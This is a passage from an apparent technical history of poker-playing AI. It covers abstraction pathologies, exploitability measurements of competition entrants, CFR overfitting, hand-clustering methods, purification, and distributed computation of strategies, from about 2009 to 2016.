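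Even with no abstraction of her own, Alice's strategy was exploitable for 491.0 when her opponent used the J.Q.K abstraction. It was exploitable for only 219.3 when she used the JQK abstraction and her opponent was unrestricted, although she then knew nothing about her own card until the public card arrived.

Adding bet sizes could also make a strategy more exploitable. In a no-limit version of Leduc, each player had 12 chips left after the ante, and the full game allowed 12 bet sizes. When the abstraction let both players bet only all their chips, Alice's strategy was exploitable for 238.0 thousandths of a chip. Adding a pot-sized bet for both players raised this to 373.3. Adding a half-pot bet as well lowered it to 185.4, and a fourth option, twice the pot, lowered it to 94.0.

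These results may depend on which equilibrium the solver happened to find. An abstract game can have many equilibria that are equally good within that game but not in the real one. Waugh and colleagues therefore wrote a second linear program that finds the least exploitable equilibrium of an abstract game. This reduced exploitability substantially in some cases, such as from 345.7 to 232.9 when Alice had no abstraction and Bob could not tell a queen from a king. But when both players had J.Q.K, even the least exploitable equilibrium was exploitable for 357.7, well above the 272.2 that the solver had found with JQ.K.

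The researchers also said they had not designed the game or the abstractions to produce these results. They called the cases "abstraction pathologies" and expected them to be common in larger poker games too.

### Why the extra detail did harm

Waugh and colleagues explained the effect with a game that has no cards. The row player chooses A or B, and the column player chooses a, b, c or d at the same time. The table gives the row player's winnings, which the column player pays.

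| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let p be the probability that the row player chooses B. The row player's average winnings against each column are then

a: 7  b: 2 + 8p  c: 8 − 3p  d: 6p

The column player will choose whichever is lowest, so the row player wants the p that maximizes the lowest value. In the full game, this is where c and d are equal. Setting 8 − 3p = 6p gives p = 8/9 and average winnings of 16/3, or about 5.33.

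If an abstraction leaves the column player only a and b, any p of at least 5/8 guarantees the row player 7, so all of these strategies are equilibria, including the correct one, 8/9. Adding c to the abstraction moves the equilibrium to the point where b and c give equal payoffs. There, 2 + 8p = 8 − 3p, so p = 6/11.

| Columns allowed | Equilibrium p | Winnings in the abstract game | Worst case in the full game |
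|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | Anything from 5/8 to 1 | 7 | Between 3.75 and 5.33 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

Adding c makes the abstract game more accurate, but the resulting strategy is worse than every equilibrium of the coarser game. Column c does well against B, so the row player shifts towards A. But A has a payoff of zero against d, which the abstract game still leaves out.

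Giving the row player more options can also do harm. If the abstraction allows only B and c, the row player must play B, which never wins less than 5 in the full game. If the abstraction adds A, the row player switches to it, because A wins 8 against c. But in the full game the column player can answer with d, and the row player wins 0. The row player is exploiting a restriction that real opponents do not have. This is probably also why Alice did so badly in Leduc when she could see every card and Bob could not.

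There is one case in which refinement is safe. If the opponent has no abstraction at all, refining the player's own abstraction can never make that player's strategy more exploitable. The proof is short. Let v be the value of the full game to the player and S the set of strategies that the player's abstraction allows. An equilibrium against an unrestricted opponent maximises the player's worst case over S, so its exploitability is

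ε = v − max over σ₁ in S of ( min over all σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) )

A finer abstraction adds strategies to S without removing any, so the maximum over S cannot fall. In the last three rows of the Leduc table, for example, exploitability falls from 219.3 to 69.0 to 55.2. The proof fails when the opponent is restricted too, because the minimum then covers only some of the replies a real opponent could make. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) proves a version of the same result, also for an opponent who can use every strategy in the full game.

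Contest teams could not use the safe case in 2009, because an unrestricted opponent needs a strategy for the whole of hold'em. Running CFR against such an opponent in the limit game would have taken about 140 terabytes of memory, according to *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012). Until that paper introduced a way to avoid storing the opponent's strategy, teams had to restrict both players.

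### Why tournaments did not reveal the problem

The largest abstract games had seemed to win the contests, which is odd if refinement could do so much harm. Waugh (2009) investigated this in a master's thesis, *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games*, with a Leduc tournament of 25 entrants, one for each combination of the five card abstractions for the player and the opponent. Each entrant played both seats, and Waugh ranked them by total bankroll and by instant runoff. These are the five entrants with the same abstraction on both sides. Exploitability is averaged over the two seats, so the figures differ from those above.

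| Abstraction on both sides | Exploitability | Bankroll rank | Runoff rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| JQK | 610.7 | 25 | 25 |
| J.QK | 373.0 | 15 | 15 |
| JQ.K | 266.5 | 9 | 8 |
| J.Q.K | 320.4 | 7 | 5 |
| None | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Both rankings placed J.Q.K above JQ.K, although J.Q.K was more exploitable. Anyone judging the two by tournament results would have concluded that the finer abstraction had improved the strategy.

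Across all 25 entrants, exploitability correlated only weakly with rank, at 0.15 for the bankroll ranking and 0.30 for the runoff. The true equilibrium of the game lost to no opponent and won the runoff, but it came fourth on bankroll, behind three strategies exploitable for between 271 and 388. One strategy with an exploitability of 620, which made it more exploitable than folding every hand, finished twelfth on bankroll.

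Waugh's explanation was that programs of this kind do not look for an opponent's weaknesses, so they win mainly when opponents make outright mistakes by playing dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Rock-paper-scissors has no dominated strategies, and its equilibrium strategy only breaks even against everyone. Poker has many, and Waugh argued that solutions to larger abstract games tend to play fewer of them. A larger abstraction could therefore help a program win more against the other entrants while leaving it more open to an opponent who knew its strategy.

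### Calculating a best response in full-size hold'em

These earlier results did not show what happened in Texas hold'em. Johanson and colleagues combined four improvements to make the best-response calculation practical for that game. The calculation gives an exact result, apart from rounding.

To calculate her best response to Bob's strategy, Alice needs to know, at each point in the game, how likely Bob would be to have played this way with each hand he might hold. The usual method works through Alice's possible hands separately and looks up Bob's strategy again for each one. Bob cannot see Alice's cards, so his probabilities are the same whatever she holds. A faster method therefore follows only the bets and the public cards. It passes forward a list of probabilities for all of Bob's hands and returns a list of values for all of Alice's. Where Alice has to act, it picks the best action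 for each of her hands. Where Bob acts or the dealer turns up a card, it adds together the lists of values for the possible actions or cards.

A player can have one of up to 1,326 hands, so this method could avoid 1,325 of every 1,326 lookups. Lookups were slow because a strategy could fill many gigabytes of disk. The researchers estimated that the method made the calculation about 110 times faster.

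**Comparing hands in order of strength.** On the river, Alice and Bob can each hold any of 1,081 two-card hands. Comparing each of Alice's hands with each of Bob's takes more than a million steps. The researchers instead sorted the hands from weakest to strongest. Two markers in Bob's list separate the hands that Alice beats, ties with and loses to. As the program moves to stronger hands for Alice, it only has to move the markers up and update the total probability in each part.

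Bob cannot hold a card that Alice has, so the program must exclude those hands. If Alice holds the king and queen of spades, the program subtracts every hand of Bob's that contains the king and every hand that contains the queen. This subtracts the king-queen hand twice, so the program adds it back once. The result is the same as from the full comparison, and the calculation ran 7.7 times faster.

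When a strategy treats equivalent suits alike, the program can calculate the result for one deal and multiply it by the number of equivalent deals. Merging deals this way made the tree of public events 21.5 times smaller.

Seven betting sequences lead to a flop, and there are 1,755 different flops once equivalent suits are merged. That makes 12,285 problems for each seat, or 24,570 in all. They could be solved in parallel because none depends on the answer to another. Each took about four and a half minutes, for a total of 76 processor-days. With 72 processors, the researchers could finish in just over a day.

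They first tried the method on very simple strategies. Their figure for a program that always raises matched one that a member of an internet poker forum had worked out in 2007. They then measured more than three dozen strategies, which took ten processor-years.

### The exploitability of the 2010 entrants

Only a program's author could supply its complete strategy, so the researchers needed their rivals to cooperate. Several agreed, including the two hobbyists who had won the heads-up limit events in 2010. The placings below are from the University of Alberta's list of the top three in each event.

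| Program | Exploitability (mb/h) | Result against Rockhopper (mb/h) | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, runoff entry | 135 | −3 ± 2 | 3rd in the runoff |
| Hyperborean, bankroll entry | 141 | −1 ± 4 | 2nd on bankroll |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 | 2nd in the runoff |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – | 1st in the runoff |
| GS6, runoff entry | 318 | −37 ± 6 | Not in the top three |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 | 1st on bankroll |
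| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 | Not in the top three |

The top three programs in the runoff finished in order of exploitability, with the most exploitable first. Rockhopper, by David Lin, won with an exploitability of 300 mb/h, more than twice that of Alberta's third-placed entry. Rockhopper won their match by only 3 mb/h. A best response would have beaten Rockhopper by 100 times that margin, but Alberta's program did not search for Rockhopper's weaknesses.

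PULPO, by Marv Andersen, won the bankroll event even though it was exploitable for 399 mb/h. Unlike the other programs in the table, it did not aim for an equilibrium. It always took the same action in the same situation, which made it easier to exploit but helped it win more from weak opponents. In an extended version of the table, Johanson reports that PULPO won 125 mb/h from Littlerock, the most exploitable program measured, while Rockhopper won 77 and Alberta's runoff entry won 70. PULPO lost 9 mb/h to Rockhopper, but its large win over Littlerock counted for much more under the bankroll rule.

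Exploitability had some bearing on the rankings. Littlerock, the most exploitable program, lost heavily to all three opponents in Johanson's table. But a match against one opponent gives only a lower limit on how much a program can lose. GGValuta lost 7 mb/h to Rockhopper, so its exploitability had to be at least about 7, and it was actually 237. Later work at Alberta found the same gap between exploitability and match results. Davis (2015) wrote that there was extensive evidence that exploitability "can correlate poorly with one-on-one performance".

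All seven programs also had serious weaknesses by professional standards. Even the best could lose 135 mb/h, nearly three times the 50 mb/h that a strong player hopes to win. Polaris finished ahead of its professional opponents in 2008, but its five component strategies were exploitable for 227 to 264 mb/h, which Johanson later called "shockingly exploitable by human standards".

### Larger abstractions in limit hold'em

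Johanson and colleagues also measured the exploitability of Alberta's own strategies from the contests and the matches against professionals between 2007 and 2010, and found that it fell consistently as the abstractions grew. The table combines figures from their paper with two from the 2012 paper, which reported on a rerun of the abstraction from Alberta's 2007 runoff entry and on Alberta's 2011 entry.

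| Strategy | Information sets in the abstract game | Exploitability (mb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 contest abstraction, recomputed | 57 million | 277 to 305, depending on the length of training |
| Polaris "Pink", 2008 match | 266 million | 235 |
| Hyperborean, 2010 runoff entry | 798 million | 135 |
| Hyperborean, 2011 runoff entry | 5.8 billion | 104 |

Between 2008 and 2010 the abstraction tripled in size and exploitability fell by 100 mb/h. The next increase made the abstraction seven times larger, but exploitability fell by only 31 mb/h. These figures do not isolate the effect of size, because Alberta was also changing how it grouped hands, which probably accounts for some of the large improvement by 2010.

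To separate the two, the researchers kept the method of grouping hands almost unchanged and varied only the number of buckets. They tried five abstractions, from 5 buckets per round (about 3.6 million information sets) to 12 (about 119 million), and each larger one gave a slightly less exploitable strategy. They then tested four methods of grouping hands at several sizes. For all four, exploitability fell as the abstractions grew, but by less and less.

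This is good evidence that larger abstractions helped in limit hold'em, and it goes against the expectation that pathologies would be common there. Johanson and colleagues concluded that pathologies "do not appear to be common" in abstractions of the types and sizes they tested.

The evidence is weaker for strict refinements, which Waugh and colleagues had asked about. A ten-bucket abstraction is not a strict refinement of an eight-bucket one, because it draws the boundaries in different places and may merge hands that the smaller one keeps apart. Only two of the comparisons used strict refinements, one splitting each of 5 buckets in two to make 10 and the other splitting each of 6 to make 12. Both refinements lowered exploitability, but the Leduc results had already proved that refinement does not always do so. Johanson's later thesis describes the link between better abstractions and stronger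 strategies as useful in practice but "not supported by any theory".

### When longer training made strategies worse

A team with more computing time could also keep the same abstraction and run CFR for longer, which in theory was bound to help within the abstract game. Johanson and colleagues measured the effect in the real game by testing strategies from different stages of training, in two abstractions of equal size. Exploitability fell quickly at first, then rose slowly and steadily, although the strategies were still improving in the abstract game.

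The 2012 paper gives figures for new runs of both abstractions on a 48-core computer.

| Abstraction | Lowest exploitability observed (mb/h) | When | Exploitability at the end of the run (mb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets per round | 277 | After 45 minutes | 305 |
| 9,000 buckets per round, with earlier buckets forgotten | 241 | Within the first hour | 289 |

All the training after the first hour made these strategies more exploitable. The researchers called this overfitting, the machine learning term for when a system keeps improving on its training data but gets worse on new data. The matrix game suggests a possible cause. An abstract equilibrium can depend on restrictions that only the abstract opponent has, and longer training would bring the strategy closer to that equilibrium, including the parts that do badly against an unrestricted player.

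Polaris's "Orange" strategy had the same 7% bonus for winning as Mr. Orange in 2007, which the designers expected to make it more exploitable. But Orange was exploitable for 227 mb/h, slightly less than the 235 mb/h of Pink, the ordinary equilibrium strategy from an abstraction of the same size. In a smaller abstraction, a 4% bonus lowered exploitability from 267 to 261 mb/h. Johanson and colleagues suggested that the false payoffs might hide some of the errors caused by abstraction, but they had no firm explanation.

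The 2011 study therefore only partly resolved the concern raised in 2009. In limit hold'em, a larger abstraction usually gave a less exploitable strategy. But solving an abstract game more accurately did not reliably do so, and its equilibrium was not always the best strategy that the abstraction allowed. Comparisons between abstractions are also less certain, because the choice of when to stop training changed the result by 28 and 48 mb/h in the two runs above. A small difference between two abstractions could therefore come from the length of training instead of the number of buckets.

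Before 2011, entrants could not have detected overfitting from their measurements, because exploitability within the abstract game kept falling throughout. The new calculation let them check a limit strategy directly, and researchers still judge abstractions this way. *Abstraction Agent* (2026), for example, scores each of its abstractions by an exact best response in the full game. No-limit hold'em was still far too large for the calculation, so researchers later had to settle for lower bounds on how much a no-limit program could lose.

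## 2010 to 2013: gains that did not come from larger machines

Alberta's limit strategies had improved by 2010, probably in part because of a new way of sorting hands. Method also contributed a good deal to the success of other winners in these years. In 2012, a hobbyist with cheap computers won both heads-up limit events.

### Grouping hands by how they might turn out

From 2007 to 2009, Alberta sorted hands by expected strength, which is a hand's strength on the river averaged over every way the remaining cards could fall. The designers ranked hands by the average of their squared strength, divided the ranking into buckets of equal size, and then split each bucket again using the ordinary average.

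A hand's expected strength is an average, so it doesn't show how the hand is likely to develop. *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with four starting hands. A pair of fours has an expected strength of 0.570, almost the same as the ten and jack of spades (0.575). A pair of sixes (0.633) nearly matches the queen and king of spades (0.634). But the pairs usually finish near their average, while the suited cards usually finish either strong or weak. A program would probably do better to put the two pairs in one bucket and the two suited hands in another.

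From 2010 Alberta compared whole distributions of final strength, using a measure called earth mover's distance. It treats a distribution as a heap of earth and counts the least work needed to reshape one heap into another. Suppose one hand always finishes with a strength of 0.5, and another finishes with 0.2 half the time and 0.8 half the time. Their averages are equal. To turn the first distribution into the second, half of the probability has to move down by 0.3 and half up by 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. For two histograms with bars p₁, p₂, … and q₁, q₂, …, a program can find the distance in a single pass:

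distance = Σₖ | (p₁ + … + pₖ) − (q₁ + … + qₖ) |

The fours are 3.1 bar widths from the sixes but 6.2 from the ten and jack.

An algorithm called k-means then forms the buckets. It starts with a guess at the centre of each bucket, assigns every hand to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of the hands assigned to it, and repeats. On the river it had to sort 2.43 billion combinations of cards into a thousand to a million buckets, so Alberta used a version that skips many of the distance calculations.

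Earth mover's distance has no advantage on the river, because no cards are left to come, so each distribution is a single value. For that round, Alberta instead divided the opponent's 169 types of starting hand into eight groups and calculated a hand's strength against each group. This measure is easier to picture with starting hands. The pair of fours and the ten and jack both win about 57% of the time against a random hand. Against a pair of eights or better, the fours win 18% of the time and the ten and jack win 32%.

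### Forgetting earlier rounds

With perfect recall, the program keeps a record of every bucket its cards have been in, so ten buckets per round become 10,000 sequences by the river. A hand that started weak and became strong is treated separately from one that was strong throughout, even if the two are now equally good. With imperfect recall, the program still keeps a record of all the betting but discards its earlier buckets, so the designers can sort all the river hands together into buckets suited to that round.

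Forgetting also lets designers move memory from one round to another. There are 630 betting sequences that lead to a decision on the turn and 5,670 that lead to one on the river, so removing one river bucket makes room for nine on the turn or 81 on the flop. These two abstractions are almost exactly the same size:

| | Before the flop | Flop | Turn | River | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
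| Perfect recall, ten buckets per round | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 57,330,780 |
| Imperfect recall, memory redistributed | 169 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 57,331,352 |

The second abstraction has a tenth fewer river buckets than the first, but it has 90 times as many on the flop and keeps every type of starting hand separate. A perfect-recall abstraction with 169 buckets before the flop could split each bucket into only four in each later round.

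Imperfect recall has a theoretical drawback, because the proof that CFR approaches an equilibrium assumes perfect recall. A game with forgetful players may have no equilibrium in the kind of strategy that CFR produces. But CFR still runs on such games, and the resulting strategies played well. Alberta's winning equilibrium programs in the 2008 limit and no-limit events already used imperfect recall.

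### Twelve abstractions of equal size

The 2013 study tested these ideas with 12 abstractions of about 57.3 million information sets each, six using perfect recall and six using imperfect recall with redistributed memory. Johanson and colleagues ran CFR on each for four days on a 48-core computer, then played 10 million duplicate hands between every pair of strategies. In the table, "strength" means the old method based on expected strength, "distribution" means earth mover's distance, and "opponent groups" means strength against the eight groups. Results are in mb/h, and the match averages cover all 11 opponents.

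| Recall | Grouping before the river | Grouping on the river | Average match result | Exploitability with CFR | Exploitability with CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Strength | Strength | −8.1 | 288.9 | 89.6 |
| Perfect | Distribution | Opponent groups | −5.3 | 282.9 | 84.0 |
| Perfect | Opponent groups | Opponent groups | −23.3 | 330.3 | 105.5 |
| Imperfect | Strength | Strength | +1.4 | 358.2 | 94.8 |
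| Imperfect | Distribution | Strength | +15.1 | 339.9 | 80.6 |
| Imperfect | Opponent groups | Opponent groups | +17.8 | 291.6 | 73.1 |
| Imperfect | Distribution | Opponent groups | +21.2 | 282.4 | 64.8 |

Every imperfect-recall strategy beat every perfect-recall one. The strategy in the last row won all its matches and beat the one in the first row by 25.7 mb/h, with a margin of error of 1.1. The new grouping methods hardly helped under perfect recall, where the second strategy in the table beat the first by only 2.7 mb/h.

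The ordinary CFR strategies show a different pattern in exploitability. The first and last rows differ by less than 7 mb/h, and forgetting made the old grouping method considerably worse. But CFR strategies overfit to their abstractions, so these figures partly measure the overfitting. The last column avoids that problem by using CFR-BR, the 2012 method that gives the opponent every distinction in the full game and searches for the least exploitable strategy that an abstraction can express. With CFR-BR, the best new abstraction was 28% less exploitable than the old one. The top three abstractions were the same as in the matches, in the same order.

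The gain came from combining forgetting with a redistribution of memory. With imperfect recall and the original 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 buckets, CFR-BR gave an exploitability of 89.8, slightly worse than the 84.0 for the matching perfect-recall abstraction. Redistributing the memory lowered exploitability to 64.8. The researchers also tried five sizes of abstraction, and the combination of all the new methods was the least exploitable at every size. Its lead over the old method grew with the size of the abstraction, so a team with more memory had more to gain from better grouping.

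CFR-BR produced strategies that were far less exploitable than ordinary CFR strategies from the same abstraction but tended to lose slightly to them. A contest entrant therefore had little reason to use it.

### Always playing the most probable action

Carnegie Mellon found a way to improve a program's play without computing a new solution. Purification keeps only the most probable action, so where an equilibrium strategy bets 51% of the time and checks 49%, the program always bets. Thresholding, a milder method, removes actions whose probability is below a cut-off and scales up the rest. With a cut-off of 15%, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 67%, 33% and 0%.

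Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, argued that rare actions in an abstract equilibrium often come from the coarseness of the abstraction or from a solver that had not finished. They proved that purification can help by any amount, using a game like this one, where the numbers are the row player's winnings:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
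| **Up** | 2 | 0 | −31 |
| **Down** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If an abstraction omits Right, its equilibrium plays Up with probability 1/3 and Down with probability 2/3. In the full game the column player chooses Right, and the row player loses 11 on average. The purified strategy always plays Down and loses only 1. In other games purification can do as much harm as it does good here.

In practice, purification helped more often than it hurt. The researchers generated 1.5 million random games with four actions per player and solved an abstraction of each with three actions per player. Against an equilibrium opponent, purification improved the result in 17.4% of the games, worsened it in 11.5% and made no difference in the rest. In Leduc hold'em, it improved 19 of 24 abstract strategies. With the J.Q.K abstraction on both sides, for example, the loss to an equilibrium opponent fell from 46.2 to 1.9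 thousandths of a small bet per hand. These tests show that purification removes mistakes, but they provide little evidence about how exploitable the purified strategies are, because an equilibrium opponent does not adapt to a predictable player.

Carnegie Mellon entered two versions of Tartanian4 in the 2010 no-limit contest, which used the full-size game. Both had the same abstraction and solver, but the bankroll version used purification and the runoff version used thresholding with a cut-off of 15%. According to Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (2010), the purified version won the bankroll event and the thresholded version came third in the runoff.

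| Opponent | Result with thresholding (mb/h) | Result with purification (mb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| c4tw, runoff entry | +5,334 | +4,754 |
| c4tw, bankroll entry | +8,431 | +8,669 |
| Hyperborean, runoff entry | −248 | −122 |
| Hyperborean, bankroll entry | −364 | −220 |
| PokerBotSLO | +108 | +159 |
| SartreNL | −42 | +13 |

The purified version also beat the unpurified version by 80 mb/h, with a margin of error of 23. Against each opponent except c4tw, purification gained between 51 and 144 mb/h, though the smallest of these gains is within the combined margin of error. Purification did not make Tartanian4 the strongest program in the field, since it lost heavily to Alberta's bankroll entry, which finished third. Tartanian4 owed its first place to weaker opponents. The bankroll version of c4tw lost more than ten times as much to it as a player would lose by folding every hand.

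Opponents did not exploit predictable play because few of them looked for it. Of the 17 programs with descriptions in 2010, 15 played a fixed strategy. PULPO won that year's limit bankroll event with equally predictable play.

Ganzfried and colleagues then measured the worst case in limit hold'em. Carnegie Mellon's GS6 was exploitable for 464 mb/h unmodified, 318 with a 15% cut-off and 350 after purification. Every increase in the cut-off made Alberta's Hyperborean more exploitable, and purification raised its exploitability from 235 to 437. (The 235 is 100 higher than the 2011 measurement, so this may have been a different version.) Ganzfried and colleagues suggested that Hyperborean had a finer abstraction, which left fewer errors for purification to remove. Carnegie Mellon continued to adjust its solutions after solving, including those for Tartanian7, a later champion. Brown, Ganzfried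 and Sandholm describe that program in *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing*.

### Three-player programs built from pieces

Three-player limit hold'em has about 5 × 10¹⁷ information sets, more than a thousand times as many as the two-player game. Alberta won both three-player events in 2010 and again in 2012. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) describes how Alberta's programs developed. The 2009 runoff winner used a single strategy from a very coarse abstraction. In 2010 and 2011 Alberta added "experts", separate strategies that took over in common situations where one player had folded early. Far fewer betting sequences are possible with only two players left, so an expert could use many more buckets.

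In 2012 Gibson's team divided the game by importance instead. Using the 2011 match logs, they took each betting sequence and multiplied how often their program had to act there by the number of chips in the pot. At the start of a hand, for example, the program acted first a third of the time with 15 chips in the pot, which gives a value of 5. They counted a sequence as important if its value was above 0.01 or if it led to a sequence whose value was. Only 0.023% of the betting sequences qualified. The team used a very fine abstraction for these and a coarse one for the rest.

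| | Before the flop | Flop | Turn | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, experts | 169 | 180,000 | 540,000 | 78,480 |
| 2011, everything else | 169 | 10,000 | 5,450 | 500 |
| 2012, important sequences | 169 | 180,000 | 765,000 | 840,000 |
| 2012, everything else | 169 | 1,800 | 200 | 50 |

Alberta had solved the 2011 experts separately from the main strategy, which risked the same mismatch between pieces as in its 2006 program. In 2012 it solved the experts and the main strategy together. The whole 2012 abstract game had 2.5 billion information sets, compared with 5.9 billion for the main 2011 strategy alone. The computation took 16 days on 48 processors and used less than 100 gigabytes of memory.

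The 2012 program won the bankroll event by 32 mb/h over Little.Rock and also won the runoff. Gibson then played the runoff winners of four years against one another:

| Year of program | Average result (mb/h) |
|---|---|
| 2009 | −26 ± 4 |
| 2010 | −10 ± 4 |
| 2011 | +11 ± 4 |
| 2012 | +24 ± 4 |

The last step gained 13 mb/h with a smaller abstract game. The earlier steps used both finer abstractions and new experts, so it is unclear how much each contributed. All four programs also came from Alberta.

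Gibson found a further saving too late for the contest. CFR normally stores numbers for both the current and average strategies, but the proof that the average approaches equilibrium does not cover three-player games. When Gibson kept only the current strategy, the same abstract game needed half the memory. After five days of training, this strategy did better against the earlier winners than the average strategy had after 20 days.

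### Slumbot and the other entrants of 2012

Slumbot won both heads-up limit events in 2012. Its creator, the independent programmer Eric Jackson, also co-chaired the contest that year. Like Alberta's runoff entry, Slumbot played an approximate equilibrium computed with CFR. Alberta used supercomputers from two Canadian research networks, while Jackson used only low-end machines. They did not have enough memory to hold the strategy, so Jackson stored its data on disk. This was slow, and the computation took four months.

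But disk space is cheap, so Slumbot could use much less abstraction than its rivals. IEEE Spectrum credited this with bringing it closer to a true equilibrium than any other entrant, but gave no exploitability figure, size of abstract game or number of machines. Slumbot therefore fits the old pattern in which the program built on the finest abstraction won, but it did not need expensive hardware, because Jackson replaced memory with disk space and time. Alberta's runoff entry finished a close second. Slumbot later moved to no-limit and came second in the 2016 runoff, according to Waugh's corrected results.

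Alberta's bankroll entry came only fourth. For each hand, it mixed a small set of strategies according to estimates of what each would earn. This was meant to win more from weak players, and it did against a few. In many other matches the ordinary equilibrium strategy would have earned more, probably because most opponents played close to equilibrium and left little to exploit.

In no-limit, Alberta improved its choice of bet sizes. Gibson (2012), in *Meet Hyperborean, the Poker-Playing AI*, explained that a new algorithm picked a bet size separately for each decision, alongside folding, calling and betting all its chips. Opponents had to translate these unusual bets into sizes from their own abstractions, often badly, and the new program won many chips this way from Alberta's earlier no-limit entries. Carnegie Mellon's Tartanian5, which finished second to the new program in the 2012 runoff,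 had a new rule for interpreting such bets.

Auckland's Sartre searched the logs of earlier contests for situations like the current one and chose the action that had worked best, instead of computing an equilibrium. Its no-limit version came second in the 2010 runoff. Sartre needed no large computation of its own, but the logs contained hands played by programs that did, so it probably benefited from their authors' hardware.

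### What the older groupings could not distinguish

*Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, a 2025 paper, found that these methods of grouping hands had discarded more information than their designers realised. It calculates the most classes of hand a method could tell apart using only how often a hand will win, tie or lose, with no information from earlier rounds.

| Round | All classes, with equivalent suits merged | Distinguishable without history | Distinguishable with history |
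|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Flop | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| Turn | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| River | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

On the river, an opponent can hold only 990 different hands, and many deals give the same counts of wins, ties and losses against them. A method that groups hands by these counts alone can therefore use at most 20,687 river buckets, however much memory is available. This limit applies to grouping by expected strength and to a later version of clustering by distribution. It should not apply to Alberta's eight opponent groups, which can separate two hands with the same overall chance of winning.

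The same researchers tested the effect of history in Numeral211 hold'em, a game they designed with 40 cards and three betting rounds. Strategies that used the history of a hand came close to strategies with no loss of information, while strategies that ignored history were clearly more exploitable. But the abstractions with history also had about 13 times as many classes in the last round, so their larger size could explain the result.

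Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *KrwEmd*, removed this advantage by comparing methods with equal numbers of buckets. Their method records a hand's chances of winning, tying and losing now and in each earlier round. The distance between two hands is a weighted sum:

D = w₀ · d₀ + w₁ · d₁ + w₂ · d₂

Here d₀ is the earth mover's distance between the hands' current chances, and d₁ and d₂ are the distances one and two rounds earlier. With 100, 225 and 396 buckets in the three rounds, this method gave less exploitable strategies than both older methods for all the weights Fu and colleagues tried. The best weights were 16, 4 and 1, so recent information mattered most. This agrees with the 2013 finding that memory is better used on the current round, but it suggests that discarding all information from earlier rounds was a mistake. Fu and colleagues have not shown how large the gain would be in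 Texas hold'em.

### How much came from method

Alberta's experiments in heads-up limit allow a rough comparison between the new methods and larger abstractions. In the 2007 tests, a ten-bucket strategy had about 16 times as many information sets as a five-bucket one and beat it by 20 mb/h. In 2013, better grouping and imperfect recall together gained 25.7 mb/h with no increase in size. By this estimate, the new methods helped about as much as making the abstraction 16 times larger, or slightly more. The true figure could be well above or below 16, because the strategies in the two experiments trained for different lengths of time and extra size helps less as abstractions grow.

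Abstraction size probably affected exploitability more than method did. With ordinary CFR, which the contest programs used, the 2013 methods lowered exploitability by only about 2% at 57 million information sets. Alberta used the new methods in both 2010 and 2011, but its 2011 abstraction was seven times larger, and exploitability fell by 23%. No experiment has separated the effects of method and size in the larger fall between 2008 and 2010.

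In no-limit, purification gained 80 mb/h in a direct match, more than any of the limit methods gained, and required no extra computation. That figure comes from a single abstraction, and the gain would probably have been smaller with a finer one.

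## 2014 to 2016: Carnegie Mellon's entrants computed on supercomputers

Carnegie Mellon won both heads-up no-limit events in 2014 with Tartanian7, and both again in 2016 with Baby Tartanian8. Its researchers computed both programs' strategies on supercomputers, using a version of CFR that could run on many separate computers at once. Each strategy took more than a million processor-hours to compute, compared with about 1,300 for Alberta's limit winner in 2007. Yet the programs' leads over their strongest rivals were only 12 to 33 mb/h.

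### Why CFR was slow on a supercomputer

By 2014 the strongest hold'em programs used Monte Carlo CFR, which explores only a random part of the game on each iteration. Carnegie Mellon started from a version called external sampling, which alternates between updating the two players' regrets. On Alice's turn, the algorithm deals random cards, tries every action at each of her decisions, and picks one action at random at each of Bob's. It then updates her regrets at every one of her information sets it visited.

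For each update, a core (processing unit) has to read numbers from memory and write new ones back. This is quick on a server whose cores share one fast memory, but Brown and colleagues put the upper end of commonly available servers at about 64 cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. Their supercomputer, Blacklight, was made up of blades, which are separate computers plugged into a rack. Each blade they used had 16 cores and 128 gigabytes. A core could reach memory on its own blade in 130 nanoseconds but needed about a microsecond to reach memory on another blade.

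Imperfect recall made this worse, because the data for successive rounds of one hand could be on different blades. Cores working on the same information set could also overwrite each other's results or have to wait for each other.

### Dividing the game by the flop

Brown and colleagues sorted the 1,755 different flops into 60 groups and gave each group its own blade. The program kept track of the group for the rest of the hand, so every later information set was on the same blade. It could still discard other details that no longer mattered, which kept most of the benefit of imperfect recall, but designers could no longer put hands from different flop groups in the same bucket.

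To find similar flops, the researchers used an existing abstraction with 5,000 flop buckets. A player can hold 1,176 pairs of private cards on any given flop. If cᵢ(b) is the number of those pairs that the abstraction places in bucket b on flop i, the distance between flops i and j is

d(i, j) = 1 − (1/1,176) · Σ min( cᵢ(b), cⱼ(b) )

where the sum covers all the buckets. The distance is 0 if both flops put the same number of hands in every bucket, and 1 if they have no bucket in common.

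An earlier method compared flops separately for each private hand, which could make similar flops look different. For example, a player with four-three has a pair on the flop ace-king-three but only a chance of a straight on ace-king-two, while the reverse is true for a player with four-two. The earlier method found a large difference for both hands. The new method counts one pair and one possible straight on each flop, so these hands add nothing to the distance between the flops.

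A separate "head" core handled the betting before the flop. Each iteration went as follows:

1. The head core dealt the private cards and recorded every betting sequence that reached a flop.
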